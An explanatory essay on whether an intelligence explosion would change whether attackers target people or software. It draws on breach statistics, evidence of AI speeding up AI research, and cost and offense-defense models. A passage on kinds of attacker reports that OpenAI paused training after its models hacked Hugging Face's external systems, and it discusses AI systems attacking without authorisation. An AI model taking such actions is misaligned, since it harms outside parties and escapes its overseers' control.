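# Would an intelligence explosion change whether attackers target people or software?

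## What does the question mean?

Attackers get into computer systems mainly by deceiving a person who has legitimate access or by using a flaw in the software or hardware. Security professionals have long called people the weakest link. The question is whether that judgement would hold after a very rapid rise in AI capability. Answering it requires fairly exact terms, and an ordinary break-in illustrates most of them.

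### One break-in, told two ways

In a hypothetical attack, an accounts clerk at a freight company with two hundred employees gets a phone call from a man who claims to work for IT support. He says her account has a fault and she needs to approve a login request on her phone. The request came from his own attempt to log in as her, so when she approves it, he can read her email and open every customer file she can. By the weekend, his group has copied the files and is demanding money not to publish them.

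In a second version of the story, there is no phone call. The company runs a server where customers upload shipping documents. Three weeks ago the maker of the server's software announced a flaw and released a fix, which the company's only system administrator plans to install at the end of the month. The same group finds the server on the internet, gets in through the flaw, copies the same files and makes the same demand.

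What happened to the clerk is social engineering, which means getting a person to do something that helps an attacker, by deception, pressure or impersonation. The server had a technical vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs a working method, called an exploit, and building one can take much more skill than reading the announcement. The corrected version is called a patch, and it protects a system only once someone installs it there. The freight company had not installed the patch, although it had existed for three weeks. If the maker had not known of the flaw, or had not yet repaired it, the flaw would have been a zero-day, and the company would have had no patch to install.

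The company's attack surface is every point, human or technical, where someone could attack it: the clerk and her 199 colleagues, the server, the laptops, the phone system, and the suppliers who hold passwords. Initial access is the step by which an attacker first gets in. The two stories differ only in how the attacker gains initial access.

Real cases are harder to classify. The server was open partly because an administrator put off a chore, which is a kind of human failing, although nobody deceived him. An intruder may log in with a password bought from another criminal, who may have got it through a fake website or malware on the clerk's home computer. The investigator sees only a valid password. Someone who came in through the server may then write to the clerk from a colleague's real account. The share of breaches that analysts attribute to people therefore depends heavily on whether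 they count only the first step or any step, and on whether they count mistakes as well as deceptions.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could presumably do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

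In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. The systems need to be good at AI research before the process begins, but they don't need to surpass everyone at everything, as Good's definition required.

Good's reasoning makes it plausible that a loop could start, but whether the loop then speeds up is a separate question. Suppose that human researchers need twelve months to build the next generation of AI, and that this generation doubles the speed of research. The following generation then takes six months. If each generation doubles the speed again, the next takes three months, then one and a half, and the endless series fits inside twenty-four months. In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results would cut it off well before that. If the first doubling is the only one, each generation takes six months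 from then on, so progress is faster but there is no explosion. If the speed doubles with every generation but each is also twice as hard to build as the one before, the difficulty cancels the gain and every generation takes twelve months. The dispute is therefore largely about whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

A modern version of the argument considers a growing number of AI workers instead of one brilliant machine. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends allow the number of AI systems at a given level to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once the AI contribution matched the human one, total research effort would grow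 at close to the AI rate if the trends held that long, which is far from certain. The paper also argues that the acceleration would be uneven, since people's thinking and learning are hard to speed up and many institutions run on fixed schedules. This unevenness matters for security because attackers can target both software and people.

### How much AI research AI now does

The share of Anthropic's merged code written by its Claude models rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By August, Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This is one level below full autonomy on Anthropic's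 scale, and Anthropic rated none of the research it measured as fully autonomous.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a narrower measure, which is how often the company's AI agents finish a research task unaided. Agents are AI systems that act through tools such as a command line. Their estimated success rate rises from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies widely around the average, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

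Laboratories have reasons to present their own products well, so outside evidence carries more weight. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help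 from AI*.

The estimate is less certain than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

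Even at face value, a doubled pace falls short of a self-sustaining loop. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes "AI R&D automation", the growing delegation of research work to AI, from "recursive self-improvement", the full automation of the process with no human intervention. The evidence so far is of delegation. CNA reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Most of the gain came from people working with AI assistance. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive on average, while the models improved at only about twice the earlier rate. The employees may have overestimated their productivity, and much of the work that drives progress may also be work that an assistant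 does not speed up.

One experiment at Anthropic shows which part of the work people still do. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best attainable result in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic concedes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

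People disagree about how soon that human part might disappear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads METR's findings as putting full recursive self-improvement less than a year away on a "naive extrapolation", with no clear bottleneck. METR reported seeing no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so its findings are a weak basis for predicting a date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

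*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who tested publicly available models for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The evidence at the end of 2026 suggests that AI has made AI research faster, at least at Anthropic, though outsiders cannot determine by how much, and that the research still depends on people.

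### Four meanings of "main attack surface"

People who call employees the weakest link seldom say what they are measuring. They may mean that attackers use the human route most often, that it takes the fewest resources, that it leads to the greatest losses, or that it would still work against an organisation that had done everything else right. Each is a reasonable sense in which people could be the main route of attack, but evidence for one can be useless for another.

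Some invented figures show how much the answer by frequency can differ from the answer by loss. Say that a hundred freight companies suffer break-ins in a year. Seventy start with a deceived employee and cost the victim $50,000 on average. The other thirty start with an unpatched server and cost $400,000 on average, because the intruder reaches every customer's files at once. Deceived employees account for more than twice as many break-ins as unpatched servers, but only $3.5 million in losses against $12 million.

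The attacker's costs need not follow either count. Suppose the group spends $1,000 on each successful deception but only $200 on each server, because one ready-made exploit works on every machine that lacks the patch. The server route is cheaper, but the group still uses it less because it runs out of unpatched servers long before it runs out of employees to deceive.

These figures don't show how attackers would get into a company that installs every patch within hours and has moved its staff to phishing-resistant logins, such as hardware keys, which give the user no secret to hand to a fake site. The caller and the ready-made exploit both fail there. An attacker might need a technical route, such as a zero-day, or a human one, such as bribing or threatening an insider. Counts of ordinary break-ins would not reveal which, because nearly all of them are against weaker targets.

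Which sense matters depends on who is asking. Frequency matters most to a small firm that wants to know what will probably hit it next year, losses to its insurer, and cost to anyone trying to predict how attackers will change their habits. A laboratory guarding the most capable AI models, or a power grid operator, needs to know which route still works against good defences. An intelligence explosion could also move the answers in opposite directions. For instance, attackers might flood ordinary firms with convincing phone calls but breach the best-defended targets only through newly discovered software flaws.

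### Three kinds of attacker

Criminals who use AI want money, and most of them do not much care who it comes from. If one company is well defended, they can try another, so whether they target people or software depends largely on what each kind of attack costs and how many easy targets there are.

States that use AI often want something specific, such as one ministry's correspondence or one company's designs, so they cannot switch to an easier target. They can buy zero-days, spend months cultivating an insider, or do both at once. Their choices are most relevant to the question of what still works against strong defences.

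An AI system may also attack without authorisation, meaning that nobody with authority over it asked for or approved the attack, even if someone gave it the task it was doing at the time. This has already happened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The economics of crime are a poor guide to such an attacker, because it has no obvious need for money and may start with working access to an organisation's own computers.

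## Do attackers get in through people or through software today?

Software flaws are now the most common way in for attackers, according to the latest edition of a yearly study of breaches by Verizon, the American telecoms company. This appears to contradict the belief that people are the weakest link, which usually comes with a statistic. SANS Institute's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), a commentary from a security-training organisation, calls people the greatest risk to an organisation and cites Verizon's figure that they played a part in 68% of breaches.

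Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. A breach here means an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. The most common first steps were:

- an exploited vulnerability, in 31% of breaches
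- phishing, in 16%: a deceptive email or text that asks the recipient to click a link, download a file or enter a password
- credential abuse, in 13%: logging in with a password or other login secret that belongs to someone else
- pretexting, in 6%: deception in a live exchange, such as the phone call to the freight company's clerk

Yet 62% of breaches involved what Verizon calls the human element, meaning that a person's action or error played a part at some stage.

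### First step and any step

The 31% and the 62% measure different things in different sets of breaches. The 31% is the share of breaches in which the earliest step investigators could identify was an exploited vulnerability. That calculation leaves out breaches that came from employees' mistakes or from insiders misusing their access. The 62% is the share of all breaches that had a human element at any stage. Roughly 6,200 breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, and around 14,000 had a human element. Some breaches belong to both groups, but even with no overlap the two would total about 20,200, which is within the sample of more than 22,000.

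Three invented breaches at the freight company show how the classification works. The first is the phone call, in which the caller talked the clerk into approving a login request on her phone. He must already have had her password, since his login attempt got far enough to send the request. In the second, a group enters through a flaw in the customer server, finds little of value there, and opens the main archive with an employee's password that malware had stolen months earlier. In the third, there is no attacker, and a stranger reads the customer list because the clerk sent it to the wrong email address.

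| Measure | Phone call | Server flaw, then stolen password | Misaddressed email |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Pretexting | Exploited vulnerability | Left out |
| Credential abuse at any step | Yes | Yes | Left out |
| Social engineering pattern | Yes | No | No |
| Human element | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "pattern" row uses Verizon's classification of breaches by their overall character. Social engineering accounts for 16% of breaches, and "system intrusion" accounts for about 60%. System intrusion covers more complex attacks that combine malware with hacking and usually end in ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's files for ransom. A breach that starts with a phishing email can be classified as system intrusion if the rest of it fits that pattern. It is a coincidence that phishing as a first step also accounts for 16%. Deception appeared at some step in 21% of breaches,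 across all patterns.

Investigators find many breaches like the second one, which involved both a software flaw and a password. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability and exploited one at some point in 32%, so they seem to use vulnerabilities mainly to get in. They began 13% of breaches by abusing credentials but did so at some point in 39%. They therefore use stolen passwords more often to get further in than to gain entry, although the samples behind these percentages differ slightly.

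Passwords also make it hard to say whether attackers get in more often through people or through software. Phishing and pretexting together began 22% of breaches, compared with 31% for exploited vulnerabilities. Adding credential abuse brings the total for people to 35%, more than for software. Whether to add it depends on how the attackers got the passwords, which Verizon says is often unknown. Some may come from an earlier breach at another company, in which nobody deceived the employee. About a third of breaches began in other ways.

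How often attackers use each route also varies by industry. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), exploited vulnerabilities began 38% of breaches in manufacturing, while phishing began 13%. In finance and insurance the two were nearly equal, at 22% and 20%.

### What the human element includes

The human element covers more than its use in security training suggests. In Verizon's 2023 report, it was involved in 74% of breaches and included errors, insiders' misuse of their privileges, stolen credentials and social engineering, according to slides reproduced in *VISN Forum 2024 April Incident Insights* (2024) from OVIC, the information regulator of the Australian state of Victoria. The figure fell to 68% the following year, but SANS Institute points out that Verizon had stopped counting malicious insiders, so some of the drop came from the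 change of definition. Verizon made the change to give "a clearer metric of what security awareness can effect", as quoted in JD Supra's *How Bad Is It Out There*.

The total was about 60% in the 2025 edition, and DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, reproduces the breakdown. Credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions (Verizon's term for deception and manipulation) in 23%, errors in 14%, and interaction with malware in 7%. The figures add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of these.

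People are involved in 62% of breaches, but attackers deceive them in only about one breach in five. A company that buys a course on spotting fake emails would therefore address perhaps a third of the breaches that involve people. The rest involve things like passwords that someone else may have lost and spreadsheets sent to the wrong address.

### Three editions compared

The share of breaches that begin with an exploited vulnerability has more than doubled in two years. The table uses the 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report and earlier figures from Verizon's announcement of the 2024 edition, Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), Alger's *Verizon 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report shows rise in cyberattacks* (2025) and Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

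| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Nov 2022 to Oct 2023 | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
| Breaches | 10,626 | 12,195 | More than 22,000 |
| Began with exploited vulnerability | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Began with credential abuse | 38% | 22% | 13% |
| Began with phishing | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| Began with pretexting | Not listed | Not listed | 6% |
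| Social engineering pattern | 22% | 17% | 16% |
| Human element | 68% | About 60% | 62% |

The 38% for credentials and the 15% for phishing in the first column come from a Verdict news report, *Verizon data breach report highlights human element risks*. It describes the 38% as a share of incidents, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable with those in the later columns. The fall in credential abuse from 22% to 13% is partly due to a new category, pretexting, which was added in 2026 and took in some cases that would previously have counted as credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have been 16% without this change. The phone call to the clerk is probably one of the cases that would have moved to pretexting.

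The rise in exploited vulnerabilities is harder to dismiss, but changes in the sample may explain some of it. CPO Magazine's *2025 Verizon DBIR* (2025) reports that the researchers thought more incident reporting might have contributed to the increase in that year's edition. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and expanded its bulk collection of data from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which often rely on one flaw in a widely used product. For example, attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer program used by companies, were a major cause of the jump in the 2024 edition.

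Counting breaches also gives a lot of weight to a single successful exploit. Suppose one group uses one software flaw to break into 300 companies, while twenty other groups break into ten companies each by deceiving employees over the phone. Software then accounts for 300 of the 500 breaches, although only one of the twenty-one groups chose to attack it. The breach count is the right measure for a company that wants to know how it is likely to be breached, but it is misleading as a measure of what attackers prefer.

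Verizon's press release for the latest edition, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says the most common entry point has changed for the first time in 19 years. The report itself says its researchers have tracked attackers' first steps "for a few years now", so the comparison probably covers much less than 19 years.

### Slow patching and AI

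Accounts differ on what caused the rise. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says the researchers attribute it more to organisations falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon suggests attackers may already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, and Verizon's press release also stresses AI.

The patching explanation has better evidence. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in their systems that were on the US government's list of flaws known to be used by criminals or states, down from 38% the year before, and they had more of them to fix. No comparable measurement connects AI to the breaches in the sample. Still, Verizon warns that its data can only show correlation, and slower patching and heavier use of AI could both have contributed.

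Verizon examined how attackers use AI, with data on 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers compared the users' requests with a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50. Most of the techniques were familiar. Half of the observations concerned techniques already used by at least 55 known hacking tools or pieces of malware, and fewer than 2.5% concerned techniques with one known example or none. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risks.

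Among the requests about getting into a system, 44% concerned phishing and 32% exploiting vulnerabilities. The share of breaches that begin with phishing has hardly moved, though one might expect it to rise if AI were making phishing much more effective. Verizon suggests that AI may help attackers write fluently in a foreign language without fooling many more employees.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the number of breaches in the sample nearly doubled between the last two editions, so a constant 16% represents many more phishing breaches. Phishing could have become considerably more effective and kept the same share if exploits also became more effective. But because the sample grew, the extra phishing breaches don't prove that phishing increased overall. The Anthropic data cannot settle the matter, since they cover only what detected users of one company's models asked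 for and don't show whether the attacks worked.

The breach data also predate the strongest AI models of 2026, so they can't show any effect those models have had on how often attackers get in through people rather than software. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that the data end in October 2025, before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model shook the security industry.

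### Voice calls and text messages

Email is still the main channel for social engineering, but 41% of the breaches in that pattern involved another channel. Verizon describes a common method in which attackers cause a nuisance, such as a flood of junk email, and then contact the employee while posing as the IT help desk. The offer of help is believable because the employee has a real problem. Training people to look for bad spelling or an unfamiliar sender helps little against this method. Help-desk staff are in an especially awkward position because their job is to assist people who have lost access.

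When companies tested their staff with simulated attacks, the median click rate was 1.4% for email and close to 2% for voice and text, or about 40% higher. The comparison uses 8,395 email campaigns but only 35 voice and text campaigns, so the exact difference could easily change with more data. A click in a test also doesn't mean that a real attack would have led to a breach.

At these rates, an email campaign against a firm of 200 people would get about three clicks, and a campaign by phone or text about four. If each employee decides independently, the chance of at least one click is about 94% for email and 98% for phone or text. The channel therefore makes little difference to an attacker who can contact everyone and needs only one person to respond. It matters more when the attacker needs a particular person, such as the administrator of the customer archive, or when calls take so long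 that the attacker can make only a few.

### Losses, strong defences and cost

Verizon's percentages measure frequency, the first of the four possible meanings of "main attack surface". Reports from incident-response firms, such as Mandiant's yearly M-Trends, also measure frequency, but only among the cases each firm investigated.

The usual statistics on losses do not separate attacks through people from attacks through software, so they don't show which kind costs a company more on average. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. In an infographic on insurance, Verizon (2026) reports that insurable losses in cyber claims rose from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to around $100,000 in 2024. IBM's figure is much higher partly because it includes items such as lost business.

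The FBI's yearly totals of reported fraud losses come closer to measuring the harm from deception. They include scams against private individuals, which Verizon excludes unless an organisation's data or systems were also harmed. But people can lose their savings to a fake investment adviser without anyone breaking into a computer. Large fraud losses would therefore show that deceiving people is profitable, not that people are the main way into computer systems.

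Breach statistics are a poor guide to what still works against a well-defended target. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, points out that a case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and the details reached a data contributor. The statistics therefore leave out attacks that good defences stopped and successful attacks that nobody detected. The second omission may be serious for espionage, where the intruder wants to stay hidden.

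The report has some evidence on more capable attackers. According to its review of the year, attackers used 29% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list before their public disclosure, in effect as zero-days. About a quarter of incidents with an espionage motive involved social engineering, often over a long period. In some, the attackers posed as recruiters and built a relationship with an employee of the target. States evidently use both routes, but it is unclear from these figures which one they turn to when the other fails.

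The attacker's costs are the least well documented of the four. The closest available figures are the prices charged by access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the access. In the offers Verizon examined, an ordinary user's account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. Some brokers were selling access through well-known server flaws, mostly two to three years after the flaws became public. A ransomware group can therefore buy initial access for very little compared with the median ransom payment of $139,875. However, these prices are for finished access and do not show how much the broker spent on deceiving an employee or exploiting a server to get it.

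## Why would cheaper intelligence change which route attackers choose?

Criminals who don't care who their victims are have reason to compare what a successful break-in costs through people and through software. Much of that cost has been skilled labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that for more than a decade a shortage of skilled people has limited attackers to a few valuable targets or to generic automated attacks. AI makes some of that labour cheaper, but the saving on each route depends on how much of its cost was labour.

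### A cost model with invented numbers

A simple formula gives the expected cost of one successful entry:

C = (L/g + K) / p

L is the cost of the skilled labour in one attempt. AI divides that cost by g, so with g = 100 the same work costs a hundredth as much. K covers the costs that AI does not reduce, such as rented servers, false identities and the risk of arrest. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p. Dividing by p accounts for failures, since an attacker who succeeds one time in twenty pays for an average of twenty attempts per success.

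The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has installed all its patches, so an attacker must find a new flaw and build an exploit for it to get in through software. Each attempt costs $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in other expenses, and works half the time. Trying to deceive an employee costs $2,000 in labour and $500 in other expenses, but works only one time in twenty. A successful entry costs an average of (100,000 + 1,000)/0.5, or $202,000, through software and (2,000 + 500)/0.05, or $50,000, through people, so the attacker has good reason to target the employees.

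Suppose AI then makes labour a hundred times cheaper on both routes. The software attempt now takes $1,000 of labour plus $1,000 of other costs, so an entry costs (1,000 + 1,000)/0.5, or $4,000. The labour in a deception falls to $20, but the other $500 remains and nineteen attempts in twenty still fail, so an entry costs (20 + 500)/0.05, or $10,400. Software is now the cheaper route, even though labour became cheaper by the same factor on both. The two routes cost the same, $12,000 per entry, when labour is twenty times cheaper, and beyond that point software is cheaper.

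If AI also becomes persuasive enough that one deception in four works, getting in through people costs $520/0.25, or $2,080, which makes people the cheaper route again.

| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $202,000 | $50,000 |
| Labour 100 times cheaper | $4,000 | $10,400 |
| Labour 100 times cheaper and persuasion more effective | $4,000 | $2,080 |

Software attacks benefit more from cheap labour because labour was nearly all of their cost. Once labour costs almost nothing, the remaining cost per success is K/p, or $2,000 for software and $10,000 for people at the original success rates. After that, better AI changes which route is cheaper mainly by changing the success rates, and deception has more room to improve. Its success rate of one in twenty could rise up to twentyfold, while software's rate of one in two could at most double. Whether AI can raise the success rate against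 people that far has to be measured, and defenders can lower either rate.

The reversals also depend on the numbers assumed. If the other costs of a software attempt were $5,000 instead of $1,000, an entry through software would still cost $12,000 with labour a hundred times cheaper, and targeting people would be cheaper throughout.

The formula says less about states, which often want one particular target and might pay $202,000 without much hesitation if that route was more likely to work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, limit their own economic model to attackers who want money, partly because states that attempt sophisticated attacks already have the resources they need. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

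### Attackers can practise on software

AI may not reduce labour costs equally on both routes, because attackers can practise on a program in private. They can install a copy on their own computers and test an exploit until it works, without the maker or the eventual victim noticing.

Heelan explains in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* why private testing suits AI particularly well. An AI agent can search for a solution without human help if it has somewhere to try its ideas and a fast, accurate way to check them. Exploit development offers both, since another program can check whether an exploit lets the agent do something the target program should forbid. An attacker who pays for more computing can therefore test more ideas and is likely to find more exploits. Heelan expects the amount of AI processing a group can afford, rather than the number of hackers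 it employs, to become the limit on what it can do.

An attacker can't practice a call on a copy of the freight company's accounts clerk. They could rehearse on other people, or on an AI system playing her part, but those reactions would be weak evidence of hers. A failed call may also make her more cautious, and she may warn her colleagues.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, model how this risk affects a phishing campaign. The attacker sends a number of messages to one organisation and wants at least one click without any message being detected. If defenders learn of one message, they can find all the others. Each additional message raises both the chance of a click and the chance of discovery. In the baseline case, 3% of recipients click, software catches 1% of messages and recipients report 1.5%. The attacker does best by sending 26 messages, which gives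 a 28% chance of getting in undetected.

They then suppose that AI writes as well as a person who has researched each recipient, and that 30% of recipients click. The best number of messages falls to nine, and the chance of success rises to 84%. (Their formula gives 84% if recipients report 0.5% of the messages. At the 1.5% reporting rate they list, it gives about 77%, with eight messages as the best number.) If detection software also improves until it catches 25% of messages, the chance of success falls to 28%, and the best number of messages falls to two.

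A person could easily write nine messages, so cheap labour adds little to an attack on a single organisation. It helps much more in attacks on thousands of organisations. Lohn and Jackson conclude that organisations that are already frequent targets may see no drastic change, while those that were too obscure to interest attackers may receive many more good phishing messages. Their conclusion about frequent targets seems to depend on better detection, because without it the chance of an undetected entry roughly triples.

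Attackers lose the advantage of practising in private once they use the exploit on a real system. Heelan points out that gaining initial access, moving through a network and stealing data all involve some trial and error on the victim's machines, where a mistake can alert the defenders, who may end the whole operation. He therefore thinks his experiments are less informative about these steps than about exploit development. A company may also run software written only for its own use, which the attacker cannot copy beforehand.

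When attackers target people, AI may make one failed attempt less likely to expose the rest of the campaign. If every message is different, a report of one may not help defenders find the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes automated campaigns that use feedback to refine their tactics and reduce detection. An attacker still cannot practise on the clerk in private, but could learn from failed attempts on thousands of other people which approaches are likely to work on someone in her job.

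### One flaw can open many machines

An attacker who reuses one exploit against a hundred companies spends only a hundredth of the labour on each. With the invented figures and no AI, an entry through software then costs (1,000 + 1,000)/0.5, or $4,000. That is the same as the cost of attacking one company when AI makes labour a hundred times cheaper. Reuse helps explain why attackers already exploit popular software so often. Combining reuse with cheap AI labour lowers the cost only to $2,020.

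AI should therefore make the greatest difference to software that few people use. Carlini and colleagues calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. Attacking a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers seldom bother with the smaller program.

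Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker can make $2 from each user. An exploit costs $1 million for the popular program and $100,000 for the rare one. The attacker would make a $19 million profit on the popular program and lose $80,000 on the rare one. If AI makes both exploits a hundred times cheaper, the profit on the popular program rises by about 5%, and the loss on the rare one becomes a $19,000 profit. There are a great many rare programs, and their makers have usually had less reason and less money to secure them.

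Both papers also argue that AI does not need to be reliable to be useful for this. Carlini and colleagues note that if one attempted exploit in ten fails because the AI imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. Zhuo and colleagues expect even low success rates to be profitable, because an AI agent can keep trying thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. This holds only while failed attempts are cheap. In the cost model, if AI made labour a hundred times cheaper but only one attempt in twenty worked, an entry through software would cost $40,000, because the attacker would pay $1,000 in other costs on every attempt.

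In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread from one machine to the next through a single flaw in Microsoft Windows, affecting hundreds of thousands of computers and causing more than $4 billion in losses (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). But only about $250,000 reached the payment address, so breaking into many machines does not guarantee much income. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the attack. When many machines share a flaw, the same patch can fix it on all of them, and a widespread attack encourages people to install it.

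People have no exact equivalent of a widespread software flaw, since two employees given the same story may react differently. But an attacker can sometimes get some of the same reach by deceiving one person who can give access to many machines. An administrator may control every computer in a company, and a supplier's help desk may reset passwords for dozens of client firms. Attackers can also reuse a persuasive story, although each new victim still has to believe it.

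### People take time to reply

A program responds to an input in a fraction of a second, but an employee may take hours to open a message, or days if they are on holiday. If an attack requires ten exchanges and the employee takes two hours to answer each message, the attack lasts about twenty hours, and making the attacker's AI a thousand times faster would hardly shorten it.

Waiting for targets to respond also used to take more work, because someone had to keep track of each conversation. Automated replies can now sustain ongoing exchanges, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. An attacker can therefore wait for thousands of people at once, which raises the number of successful deceptions in a week without making each one faster. The delay matters most to an attacker who needs to reach a particular person before a deadline, and least to a criminal group that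 will accept anyone who answers.

Attacking software also isn't always faster than attacking people. People answer phone calls immediately, and a caller can press them to act before they have time to think. An intruder who has entered through software may move slowly, because a burst of unusual activity could expose them.

### Attack first, defence later

Defenders can buy cheap intelligence too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model an attacker and a defender searching the same software for flaws. They find that when both sides increase their investment together, this favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

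Take a system with ten unknown flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, neither more than ten, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (10 − D)/10. With equal effort the results are:

| Effort by each side | Usable flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
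| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost every flaw it finds. The defender has already found nearly all of them when both sides search a lot. AI that makes searching easier has the same effect as more searching by both sides, and it could initially hurt the defender even if both have equally good tools.

The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern survives if the two sides' discoveries overlap or if flaws become harder to find over time. Overlap helps the defender, because if both sides use similar AI tools that tend to find the same flaws, the attacker will have fewer to use. This might even cancel the attacker's early advantage.

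The argument is harder to sustain without the assumption that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders have the long-run advantage if they can find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. Companies change their software constantly, and if AI helps them write more of it, the supply of flaws could grow along with the ability to find them.

Even in a program that never changes, the search for flaws may never end in practice. Lohn and Jackson compare people with fuzzing, an automated technique that floods a program with inputs to make it crash. They model the rate of discovery as proportional to time raised to a power, about −3 for fuzzing and −0.4 for groups of people. If each method starts at 100 flaws a week, fuzzing is down to one flaw every ten weeks by the tenth week, while people still find about 40 a week. Speeding up fuzzing therefore exhausts the flaws it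 can find sooner, perhaps before the software goes on sale, but a faster search of the human kind may only produce a faster stream of flaws to repair.

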